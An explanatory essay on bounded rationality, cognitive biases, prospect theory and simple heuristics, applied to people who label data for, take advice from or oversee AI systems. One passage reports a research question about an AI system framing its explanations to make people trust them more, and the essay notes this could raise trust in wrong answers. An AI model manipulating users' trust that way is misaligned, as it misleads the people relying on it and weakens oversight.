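# Bounded rationality and the design of human-in-the-loop AI

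## Rational choice, its limits, and the person in the loop

Bounded rationality is rational behaviour suited to the information, time and computing power that an agent has. The term comes from Herbert Simon, a social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for his work on how organisations make decisions. He proposed the idea in the 1950s to replace the view that a rational person surveys every option and picks the best one. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) when a system depends on people to label its training examples, make decisions with its advice or watch over it while it runs. These people have limited time and information, and the system's designer has to make assumptions about how they choose.

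### The classical standard

The older picture has a precise form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lays out. Describe an option P by its possible consequences x₁, x₂ and so on, and by the probability pᵢ of each. The expected utility of the option is the average value of its consequences, each weighted by its probability:

V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

Here u(xᵢ) measures how much the person values consequence xᵢ, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest V. Suppose for simplicity that a euro is worth one unit of utility. Gamble A gives even chances of losing €10 and winning €20, so V(A) = ½(−10) + ½(20) = 5. Gamble B has the same outcomes but a two-thirds chance of losing, so V(B) = ⅔(−10) + ⅓(20) = 0. The rational chooser therefore takes A.

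This sum can describe a person's choices even if she never calculates it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that she chooses as if she were maximising V, for some utility function u, if her preferences meet three conditions. First, she can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. Second, if she ranks one gamble above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good to her as the middle one. Third, if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same proportion of a third gamble into both doesn't change that preference. The formula can therefore be used to test whether choices are consistent as well as to make them.

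Rational choice theory is very demanding as a procedure for making decisions. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's (1978) Nobel lecture, lists what a chooser would need: knowledge of all the alternatives, knowledge of the consequences of each (or the ability to work them out), certainty about how she values those consequences now and will value them later, and a single scale on which to compare them, however unlike they are. The theory treats a person as already knowing everything that follows logically from what she knows. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, noticed that someone betting on a remote digit of π must therefore compute that digit to comply fully with it, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

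Simon first met the problem in practice, when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–5. The school board and the city's public works department managed the playgrounds together. They agreed on the aims of the programme but argued constantly over how to split money between maintaining the grounds and paying play supervisors. According to Simon's economics books, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because nobody had a way to measure it. The two managers did not even mean the same thing by a playground. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children play with adult guidance.

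### Simon's proposal

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing chooser with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have in the environments where they live. The proposal depends on where one draws the line between a chooser and her problem. Economists usually treat the environment as fixed and the person as free to optimise within it. Simon remarked that part of the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". An animal's top speed limits what it can do just as a river does, and a person's capacity to calculate limits her choices in the same way. If that capacity is part of the problem, failing to find the best option overall is not necessarily a mistake.

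Simon's chess example shows how much search a simpler method can avoid. He took two middle-game positions and estimated that eight further moves by each player would allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He then searched the way he thought players do, looking for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checking the opponent's replies, and dropping the move if one of them spoiled it. This took fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. Two positions and a rough estimate are thin evidence, but the difference is about 22 orders of magnitude. Simon added that the method helps only if a good share of the positions that are in fact won can also be recognised as won. This is true of chess but may not be true of other problems.

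Herbert Simon wrote that the approximations people use may not be the best even at the level of complexity they can handle. That caveat left room for three later research programmes. The study of cognitive biases treats human shortcuts as errors to correct, while ecological rationality treats them as rules that succeed where they fit their surroundings. Resource rationality treats them as the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time and effort spent thinking.

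### Satisficing

In Simon's own model, a bounded chooser satisfices, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard and then stopping. His example was selling a house, with $15,000 as the acceptable price. The other figures below are invented.

1. The seller sets an aspiration level, the lowest price that she would count as satisfactory. She starts high, at $18,000.
2. Buyers come one at a time, and she must answer each before she meets the next. She turns down $14,000, $14,500 and $14,200.
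3. Nothing has come close, so she lowers the level to $15,000.
4. The next buyer offers $15,600. She accepts and stops looking.

She will never learn whether a fifth buyer would have paid $17,000. Instead of lowering the level after a run of poor offers, she could have kept it and widened the search, say by advertising in another town. Simon thought that persistent choosers rely more on widening the search than on lowering the level. A seller who finds good offers quickly starts to expect better ones, so her level rises.

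How much does she lose? In an appendix Simon worked out the best possible policy. On each day the seller should refuse any offer below what she can expect to get by waiting and choosing well from then on. With one offer a day,

dᵢ = E[max(yᵢ₊₁, dᵢ₊₁)]

where dᵢ is the lowest price to accept on day i, yᵢ₊₁ is the next day's offer and E is the average over what that offer might be. She solves this backwards from the last day. Suppose that she must sell within three days and that every price from $12,000 to $18,000 is equally likely. On day 3 she takes whatever comes, on average $15,000, so on day 2 she should hold out for at least $15,000. Half the time she will get it, at an average of $16,500, and otherwise she falls back on day 3. Waiting for day 2 is therefore worth $15,750, and that is her lowest acceptable price on day 1.

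The arithmetic is easy, but it requires virtually complete information about the distribution of offers on every remaining day. Simon's seller, who has no such information, watches the offers and adjusts without ever calculating a probability.

An economist may reply that satisficing is only optimising with the cost of search included. George Stigler made this argument in 1961 about the buyer of a second-hand car, who searches until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. Simon answered in his lecture that he had published the same equivalence himself, for the sale of a house, but that it missed the point because the chooser must estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that was already too complicated for her. He conceded that in the long run an aspiration level that adapts to experience might lead to the same choices as the optimum. The two sides therefore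 disagree more about what the chooser has to know than about what she eventually chooses.

### Describing, judging and advising

Claims about sellers and other decision-makers can be descriptive, normative or prescriptive. A descriptive claim is about what people do, for instance that sellers cut their price after a few bad weeks. A normative claim sets the standard for judging a decision, such as the expected sale price. A prescriptive claim is advice fitted to a particular sort of decision-maker, for instance that a seller should start high and come down, given what the seller can find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms determine what counts as a correct sum for children and adults alike, but they are a poor way to teach a six-year-old to add, and how children actually add is a question for psychologists.

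It is easy to confuse a finding about how people decide with a judgement of how well they decide or advice on how they should. An experiment in which people violate expected utility yields a descriptive finding. Concluding that they decided badly also requires assuming that expected utility was the right standard for that task, and concluding that they should try to compute it requires a further claim about what happens when people try. Differences in vocabulary add to the confusion. The economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any deviation from utility maximisation, so, as Simon noted, what Simon called bounded rationality was irrationality in Becker's terminology. The two could agree entirely about what a house-seller does and still seem to contradict each other.

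In his early work, Simon kept expected utility as the standard for judging a choice but doubted that it described how people choose. He thought there were two honest ways to give advice. One is to simplify the world until its optimum becomes computable. He and three colleagues did this for factories planning production and stocks under uncertain demand. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best rule a linear one that needed only average expected sales. The other way is to keep the model realistic and look for a plan that is good enough. Neither way is always better, and in a real factory the simplified model's "optimal" rule is at best satisfactory.

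### Three jobs for a person

A person can have at least three roles in relation to an AI system. As a teacher, she gives examples or feedback from which the system learns. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) mentions the annotator who repeatedly labels examples that a learning system selects because its predictions for them are the least certain. As an advice-taker, she sees an AI recommendation but makes the decision herself, like a judge who sees a computed risk of reoffending before deciding on parole. As an overseer, she approves, corrects or stops what the system does, like an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong.

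The advice-taker and the overseer are easy to confuse because both may be experts looking at the same output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish them with a hospital example. An AI tool analyses head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist who reads the scan with those flags and makes the diagnosis is an advice-taker. The senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who checks whether the tool's behaviour is drifting over time are overseers. They treat oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and intervene when the risk calls for it, and consider it effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer or less severe.

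One person can also hold two of the jobs at once. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months while an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. This made the tutors overseers and potentially also teachers of the assistant. However, the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it was used, and the team updated the assistant with it only once.

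Simon's limits affect each job differently. A teacher's choices are evidence about what she wants, but she may choose badly or not know what she wants until she has tried it. An advice-taker has to decide how much checking a recommendation is worth. An overseer is usually short of attention, because a system can produce more than she can read.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI use "human-in-the-loop" for almost any arrangement that involves a person. For systems in operation, Baum and Laux propose a stricter test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no output, she is in the loop, and they compare her to a gate. If the process finishes by default but she could prevent, change or override the result, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" also covers people who teach the system, so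 a workable definition is that a human-in-the-loop system cannot learn, or cannot produce its result, without a person's input. A human-on-the-loop system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in.

An established scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time". Yet if the person is too tired or busy to respond, her silence blocks the action under the first rule and allows it under the second. The same machine can also combine different kinds of control. A self-driving car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes (in the loop), choose its own route unless she overrides it (on the loop), and brake in an emergency faster than she could react. She can control the braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a form of on-the-loop control. The tutors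 were also on the loop, but they read conversations that had already taken place, so their corrections could only affect later ones.

Baum and Laux also hold that human oversight, properly speaking, is always on the loop. Someone who must click "approve" for every item is part of the process, and if she clicks out of habit, she isn't checking it. This claim is partly about what "oversight" means, and much legal writing does count approvers as overseers. The warning holds under either usage, because a required signature shows that a person was present but not whether she examined the item.

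### What "useful" could mean

The people who teach, take advice from and oversee AI systems will go on deciding imperfectly. Designers may have to work around this, but an imperfect way of deciding may also be useful in three ways. It may save enough time and effort to outweigh any loss in the quality of the choice. It may be more accurate, as when a simple tally of pros and cons predicts new cases better than a statistical model fitted to a small sample. Or it may tell an observer more about what the person wants. Someone who slips more often when two options are close reveals something about how much she prefers one to the other, while someone who always picks the better option reveals only which one she prefers.

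## Departures from the ideal as errors to correct

Like Simon, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman thought that people simplify problems they can't solve in full. Their research concentrated on the errors this causes. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people judge probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. These rules take little effort and usually work, but when they fail, different people tend to err in the same direction.

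They compared this with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which is sensible because distant objects do look less sharp. But they often overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of this sort from a standard of correct judgement. Someone who knows that the air is hazy can allow for it. The heuristics-and-biases view appeals to designers of decision aids for the same reason, because they have some hope of correcting an error they can predict.

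### Two experiments

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true figure was higher or lower, and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

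Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it, and stop too soon. The starting point can also be a person's own half-finished calculation. In one of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

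A second experiment tested whether people use base rates, meaning how common something is before one knows anything about the particular case. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. The experimenters told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how far apart the answers should be:

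odds of engineer after reading = (engineers ÷ lawyers) × (how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers)

The last term is unknown for any given sketch, but it is the same for both groups of participants, so it cancels when their odds are compared. The odds in the first group should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times the odds in the second, but the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. One sketch described Dick, a married man of 30, as able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, and gave no information about his profession. The probability that he was an engineer was therefore 70% for the first group and 30% for the second, but both groups said 50%. Participants who had no sketch to read correctly answered 70% and 30%. This shows that participants could use base rates but ignored them once they had a description to compare with their idea of an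 engineer.

### Prospect theory

The wheel and the sketches affected what people believed. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in *Prospect Theory* (1979) and revised in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), describes how people choose between gambles. Like expected utility theory, it uses a weighted sum, but it changes the values and the weights.

In prospect theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and not as a final state of their finances. A seller who gets $15,600 for her house may feel that she has gained if she thinks of the $14,000 she paid, and that she has lost if she thinks of the $17,000 her neighbour got. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is loss aversion. Each further euro also matters less than the one before, in both directions. With the median figures from 1992, the value of an outcome x is

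v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

The number 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, usually written λ.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. People give small probabilities too much weight and most others too little. If someone treats a chance of one in a thousand as three in a thousand, then, ignoring the curvature of v, a €2 lottery ticket with that chance of a €1,000 prize looks worth €3 to her, though it is worth €1 on average. A €2 insurance premium against the same chance of losing €1,000 looks like a bargain for the same reason. A utility curve that bends the same way throughout can explain either purchase but not both.

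These choices can count as errors, even though a person may simply dislike losing, because the reference point can move when nothing of substance has changed. For example, one person receives €10 and then chooses between €10 more and an even chance of €20 more. Another receives €30 and then chooses between losing €10 and an even chance of losing €20. Both are choosing between €20 for certain and an even chance of €10 or €30. Prospect theory predicts that the first will usually take the certain sum and the second will usually gamble, so whoever words the offer can steer the choice.

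Predictions depend on the size of loss aversion. Without curvature, and with equal weights on the two outcomes, the earlier gamble with an even chance of winning €20 or losing €10 is worth ½(20) − ½(10λ), or 10 − 5λ. A person should accept it if her λ is below 2 and refuse if it is above. The 1992 estimate of 2.25 implies that the typical person refuses. But that estimate was the median for 25 graduate students who chose between lotteries with no money at stake.

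*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) covers 607 estimates from 150 articles. In the 2021 working paper, the raw estimates had a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69, and about 94% were above 1, where losses and gains count equally. In the published version, the mean is 1.955 after allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. At that mean, the typical person would just accept the gamble, though the interval includes values on both sides of 2. An earlier meta-analysis that refitted a single model to the raw data behind 19 estimates gave only 1.31. Loss aversion is therefore well supported as a tendency, but a system that assumed λ = 2.25 for every user would often misjudge what users want.

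### Formulas against experts

Another body of research compares expert judgement with simple arithmetic. It goes back at least to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. To predict who would succeed or fail on parole, he counted how many of 21 facts about each man, such as his age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

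In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, after a correction to a study that Meehl had first scored for the experts, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Grove and Meehl then examined 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. "Clearly" meant a difference about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. Their experience made little or no difference. A formula is usually cheaper than an expert, so a tie is often reason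 enough to use the formula.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes found that the formula's advantage often doesn't come from carefully calculated weights. His simplest method was to choose the relevant variables, put them on a common scale and add them up. Suppose that applicants to graduate school average 650 on a test and 3.5 in grades, with standard deviations of 50 and 0.2 (invented figures). An applicant with a 750 and a 3.3 is 2 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades, for a total of 1. An applicant with a 680 and a 3.7 is 0.6 above on the test and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.6, and ranks higher.

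Dawes compared this method with several others. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
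| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row and beat fitted weights in three of the four, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its random noise. In the psychiatric example, with 861 patients, fitted weights did clearly better. The comparison with judges in the last row is weak because it covers only 23 students. Kahneman endorsed Dawes's result in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), in a passage that Cook (2013) quotes in *Robustness of equal weights*.

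The "model of the judge" is a formula fitted to a person's past judgements and then used in her place. It usually predicts better than she does because it applies her policy consistently, while she is swayed by things like the order of the cases. But formulas with random weights did about as well, provided that each variable counted in the right direction. The judges' particular weights evidently added little, and their contribution was knowing which variables mattered and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

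Dawes insisted on that contribution. In one study he cites, doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' descriptions did predict survival. The doctors could see which features of the tissue mattered but were poor at combining them into an overall rating.

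### From errors to design

If people's errors are this regular, a designer can respond in several ways. One is to let a formula make the prediction wherever it has a better record than the experts. People still choose the variables and often have to observe them too, as the Hodgkin's doctors did. Such a doctor is technically in the loop, but she has no say in how the formula combines her observations. Experts may not accept this arrangement. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, even though it had a better record than clinicians.

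Another response is to leave the decision with the person and use the machine to catch predictable mistakes. A program could display the base rate beside each case, or ask for her estimate before showing its own, so that its number doesn't become an anchor. It could also track how well her confidence matches her accuracy. Tversky and Kahneman noted that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, about 30% of the true values fell outside. They thought experience rarely corrects this because people don't naturally group their predictions by confidence and check how many came true, which a computer can do easily.

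The designer can also average out inconsistency, either with a model of the judge or by combining several people's answers. Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. If everyone puts Dick's chance of being an engineer at 50%, the average is also 50%.

In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) proposed building knowledge of cognitive biases into AI systems that work with people. They selected 20 biases and sorted them by the stage of a decision at which they arise, from how information is presented, through how people interpret, value and remember it, to the final choice. Such a system might recognise that a user is ignoring a base rate and offer a correction, or analyse a group's conversation and suggest topics its members have neglected. They proposed a research agenda but did not build or test a system, and they said it was unclear whether people show the same biases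 towards machines as towards other people.

Gulati and colleagues also ask some questions about using biases instead of correcting them, such as whether a system could frame its explanations so that people trust them more. The researchers wanted to move from manipulation to collaboration, but framing can raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. Their list of biases also includes "take-the-best", the rule of deciding on the first cue that separates two options, even though they suggest that AI systems might learn efficiently by copying it. It is odd to call a rule a bias and also recommend it, unless the rule is an error only in some settings.

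### When is it really an error?

Critics, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, have objected that some of these errors come from how the experimenter poses the problem. Suppose that 1% of head scans show bleeding, and that an AI tool flags 90% of the scans with bleeding and 10% of those without. Many people find it hard to work out how likely a flagged scan is to show bleeding, and a high answer is tempting. The same information can be given in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as one might meet them. Of 1,000 scans, 10 show bleeding, and the tool flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 990. So 9 of the 108 flagged scans, or one in twelve, show bleeding. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to compare two numbers.

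Tversky and Kahneman's own data show how much the form of a question can matter. For 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, they asked one group to name values that the true figure had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. The true figure lay beyond those values 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. A second group saw the medians of the first group's values and gave the odds that the true figure lay beyond each one. This group was too cautious, since events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman explained both results by anchoring. A critic can fairly reply that neither result shows a fixed defect in how people handle uncertainty.

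Some effects also weaken with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues in which people's choices showed no loss aversion when they faced gains and losses repeatedly, or when they made a single choice with small stakes.

In other cases the person's goal may differ from the experimenter's. Someone who needs her last €10 for the bus home has a good reason to refuse an even chance of winning €20 or losing €10, though its average payoff is positive. A participant who reads about Dick may assume that the experimenter included the sketch because it was relevant, as people normally assume about what they are told. That defence is weaker for the wheel of fortune, which participants could see was random.

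Defenders of the heuristics-and-biases view reply that many errors persist despite incentives and expertise. Payment did not reduce anchoring, and scoring rules that reward honest probabilities did not eliminate overconfidence. Tversky and Kahneman found that researchers with extensive statistical training also neglected base rates when they judged by intuition. In a study that Dawes discusses, 43 bank loan officers tried to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 80% using only the ratio of assets to liabilities. Only nine officers did better than the ratio. Brown and colleagues' estimates of loss aversion include some from stock prices and television game shows, where real money was at stake, and few features of the studies had much effect on the estimates.

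This evidence is stronger on incentives and expertise separately than on both together, because the loan officers were judging old cases, not lending their bank's money. It does rule out the idea that people would stop making these errors if they tried harder. For a designer, the right remedy depends on the cause of the error. If a radiologist overrates a flag because the tool reports percentages, the tool should report counts and leave the diagnosis to her. If she still overrates it when she sees the counts, there is a case for letting a formula combine the evidence. If she is deliberately cautious because a missed bleed is far worse than a second scan, a system that corrects her caution as an error will make her decisions worse.

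## Simple rules that succeed where they fit

Gigerenzer's objections to the heuristics-and-biases experiments are part of a larger account of good decision-making, called ecological rationality, which he developed with Peter Todd and other colleagues. On this account, a decision rule is rational to the degree that it succeeds in the environment where someone uses it. The same rule can therefore be sensible in one environment and foolish in another, and a choice that breaks an axiom of expected utility is not an error for that reason alone.

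Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of a baseball player running to catch a high ball. She fixes her gaze on the ball and adjusts her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. This brings her to where the ball comes down, and she can ignore its distance, speed and spin. The rule fails at the start of the ball's flight, when she instead has to adjust her speed so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate.

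The player saves effort, but Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules can also be more accurate. They say there is typically a point beyond which more information or computation makes a judgement less accurate, even when it takes no extra effort, and they call this a less-is-more effect. Many psychologists assume instead that simple rules sacrifice some accuracy to save effort, so that a person with unlimited time would do better to use everything she knows. Gigerenzer and Brighton also go further than Simon, whose house-seller settled for a good enough price because she couldn't work out the best policy.

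### Take-the-best

The group's best-known rule is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. Suppose that someone has to say which of two cities, Arden or Brill, has more inhabitants. She knows three cues, which are facts that tend to go with size: whether a city has a top-division football team, whether it is a state capital and whether it has a university. The validity of a cue is how often it gives the right answer in pairs where only one city has the feature:

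validity = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

In her experience, the football cue was right in 18 of 20 such pairs, the capital cue in 16 of 20 and the university cue in 14 of 20. Their validities are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. (The cities and figures are invented.)

1. She starts with the most valid cue. Both cities have a football team, so this cue doesn't separate them.
2. She moves to the next cue. Arden is a state capital and Brill is not, so she stops searching.
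3. She answers that Arden is larger.

She never asks about universities. Her answer would be the same even if Brill had one and Arden did not. Tallying, the equal-weights rule that Dawes studied, would give each city two points in that case and leave her guessing. Her answer would also stay the same if she knew ten weaker cues that all favoured Brill.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, apply take-the-best to homelessness in American cities. The most valid of their six cues was rent control, at 0.90. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with more homeless people per million inhabitants. New York also had rent control, so the rule wrongly places it above Chicago, which had 6,618 homeless people per million compared with New York's 5,024.

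In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested how often take-the-best makes such mistakes compared with other methods. They used 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The sets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. In each set, they used half of the objects to learn the order of the cues for take-the-best and the weights for a regression (a formula that fits a weight to every cue). They then tested the methods on all pairs of the remaining objects. Take-the-best picked the right object 72% of the time, tallying 69% and regression 68%. Take-the-best needed only 2.4 cues on average, while the other two methods used all of them, 7.7 on average.

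Regression fitted the first half of the data best but predicted the second half worst. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that when they asked audiences to guess the outcome beforehand, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

However, the design favoured the simple rule in one respect. The researchers turned every numerical cue into a yes-or-no cue by asking only whether a value was above or below the median, to imitate the rough knowledge that people usually have. When they repeated the test with exact values, take-the-best and regression tied at 76%. The tie is still remarkable for a rule that uses so little information, but on these data take-the-best beat regression only when the cues were reduced to yes or no.

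### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation comes from statistics, where "bias" has a different meaning from the one in Tversky and Kahneman's work. Imagine that someone learns a rule many times over, each time from a different small sample, and uses it to predict the same thing. The statistical bias is the gap between her average prediction and the truth. The variance is how widely her predictions scatter around their own average. Then

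expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict.

Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees. A rigid rule predicts 21 when fitted to half of the possible samples and 23 when fitted to the other half. Its average prediction is 22, so its bias is 2, its variance is 1 and, leaving noise aside, its expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A flexible rule predicts 17 or 23 equally often. It has no bias, but its variance is 9, so its expected squared error is 9, larger than the rigid rule's.

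If variance is inversely proportional to sample size, doubling the sample gives both rules an error of 4.5. With more data than that, the flexible rule becomes more accurate.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same pattern with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. The most flexible curves fit the sampled days most closely but predicted other days poorly, and a fairly simple curve (a degree-4 polynomial) predicted best. In an artificial version where they knew the true curve, a curve too simple to match it still predicted better than a much more flexible one that could match it.

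Take-the-best keeps variance low because it ignores how the cues depend on each other. A more careful method ranks each cue by how valid it is in the cases that the cues above it leave undecided. This takes far more computation and fits known cases better, but when Gigerenzer and Brighton used it to predict the sizes of German cities, it did worse than the simple ordering. With few cases to learn from, the estimates of how cues depend on each other are mostly noise.

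Their paper is subtitled "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", but their analysis attributes the better inferences mostly to low variance. They compared the simple and careful orderings in two artificial environments where take-the-best had no statistical bias. The simple ordering did better in one and worse in the other, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference in both. Checking that the rule matches the structure of the environment is therefore not enough to tell whether it will work.

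Take-the-best gives the same answers as the weighted sum when each cue outweighs all the later ones together, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Later cues can then never overturn the first one that separates the options. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this structure in 4 of the 20 data sets. They also proved that take-the-best usually beats tallying when there are few cues relative to the number of objects, while tallying improves as more cues become available.

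Simple rules also do well when the future is hard to predict from the past. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 methods for optimising an investment portfolio with the rule of splitting the money equally among the available funds. The optimising methods learned from ten years of stock data, while the equal split used none. Across seven investment problems, the equal split ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for a theory of optimal portfolios, split his own retirement savings equally.

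### Stronger competitors

Regression is an old method and handles small samples badly, so beating it is a modest achievement. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city data against a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to known ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when up to 40% of the cities were available for learning, but fell behind when more were available. However, the test included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that memorise. Brighton repeated the comparison with new cases only, and Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size.

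Later tests on more data are less favourable to simple rules. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 data sets. With half of each set used for learning, take-the-best was right 74.3% of the time and tallying 72.5%, against 74.7% for logistic regression. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (Buckmann and Şimşek, 2016) compared simple rules with the strongest general-purpose methods of the time, on 56 data sets with exact cue values. These methods included random forests, which combine many decision trees, and regularised regression, which shrinks its weights to avoid fitting noise. The table gives the share of correct choices.

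| Pairs to learn from | Data sets large enough | Take-the-best | Tallying | Random forest | Regularised regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 68.9% | 69.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| 20 | 34 | 71.2% | 71.0% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| 50 | 19 | 73.9% | 72.7% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| 90 | 14 | 75.8% | 73.9% | 76.7% | 77.7% |

The simple rules trail in every row, including the one with only ten pairs, where the bias-variance argument should favour them most. But the largest gap at any sample size between the best simple rule and the best algorithm is only 3.7 percentage points. One pass through the data took 0.4 seconds for take-the-best, two minutes for a random forest and almost five hours for the slowest method. These averages support the older defence of heuristics, that they save a great deal of effort for a small loss of accuracy, better than they support less-is-more.

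Averages hide large differences between data sets. *Simple Regression Models* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2017) tested how well simple rules predict a number, such as a price, rather than choose between two options. The tests covered 60 data sets and gave each method between 4 and 100 cases to learn from. With fewer than 15 cases, equal weights and a rule that weights cues by rank had the lowest average error. With larger samples, the complex methods did better on average. But a simple rule was best at nearly every sample size in 22 of the data sets, and at half or more of the sizes in another 21. Complex methods dominated in the remaining 17.

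At least one simple rule did well in nearly every data set, but which one varied. Using only the best cue was the worst or second-worst method throughout in 23 data sets, but the best throughout in one about SAT scores. Weighting cues equally was the best method throughout in six data sets and by far the worst over long stretches in four others. Lichtenberg and Şimşek identified the successful rules after seeing the results, whereas a person facing a new problem has to choose a rule beforehand. They name this choice as the main question for later work.

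### Objections and replies

Choosing a rule is also the most serious difficulty for ecological rationality as a theory of how people think. If people have a toolbox of rules, the theory has to explain how they pick the right one. Gigerenzer and Brighton concede that this process is far from fully understood, but they describe three influences on it.

Memory helps determine which rule a person can use. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can bet on the one she recognises, a rule that predicted Wimbledon matches in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings. If she knows several facts about both players, that rule no longer applies, but she can use take-the-best. People also seem to judge whether a rule suits the question. Recognising a Swiss city's name is a good guide to its population but not to its distance from the town of Interlaken. In an experiment by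 Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition to judge population and only 54% to judge distance, though this means about half still used it where it was almost useless.

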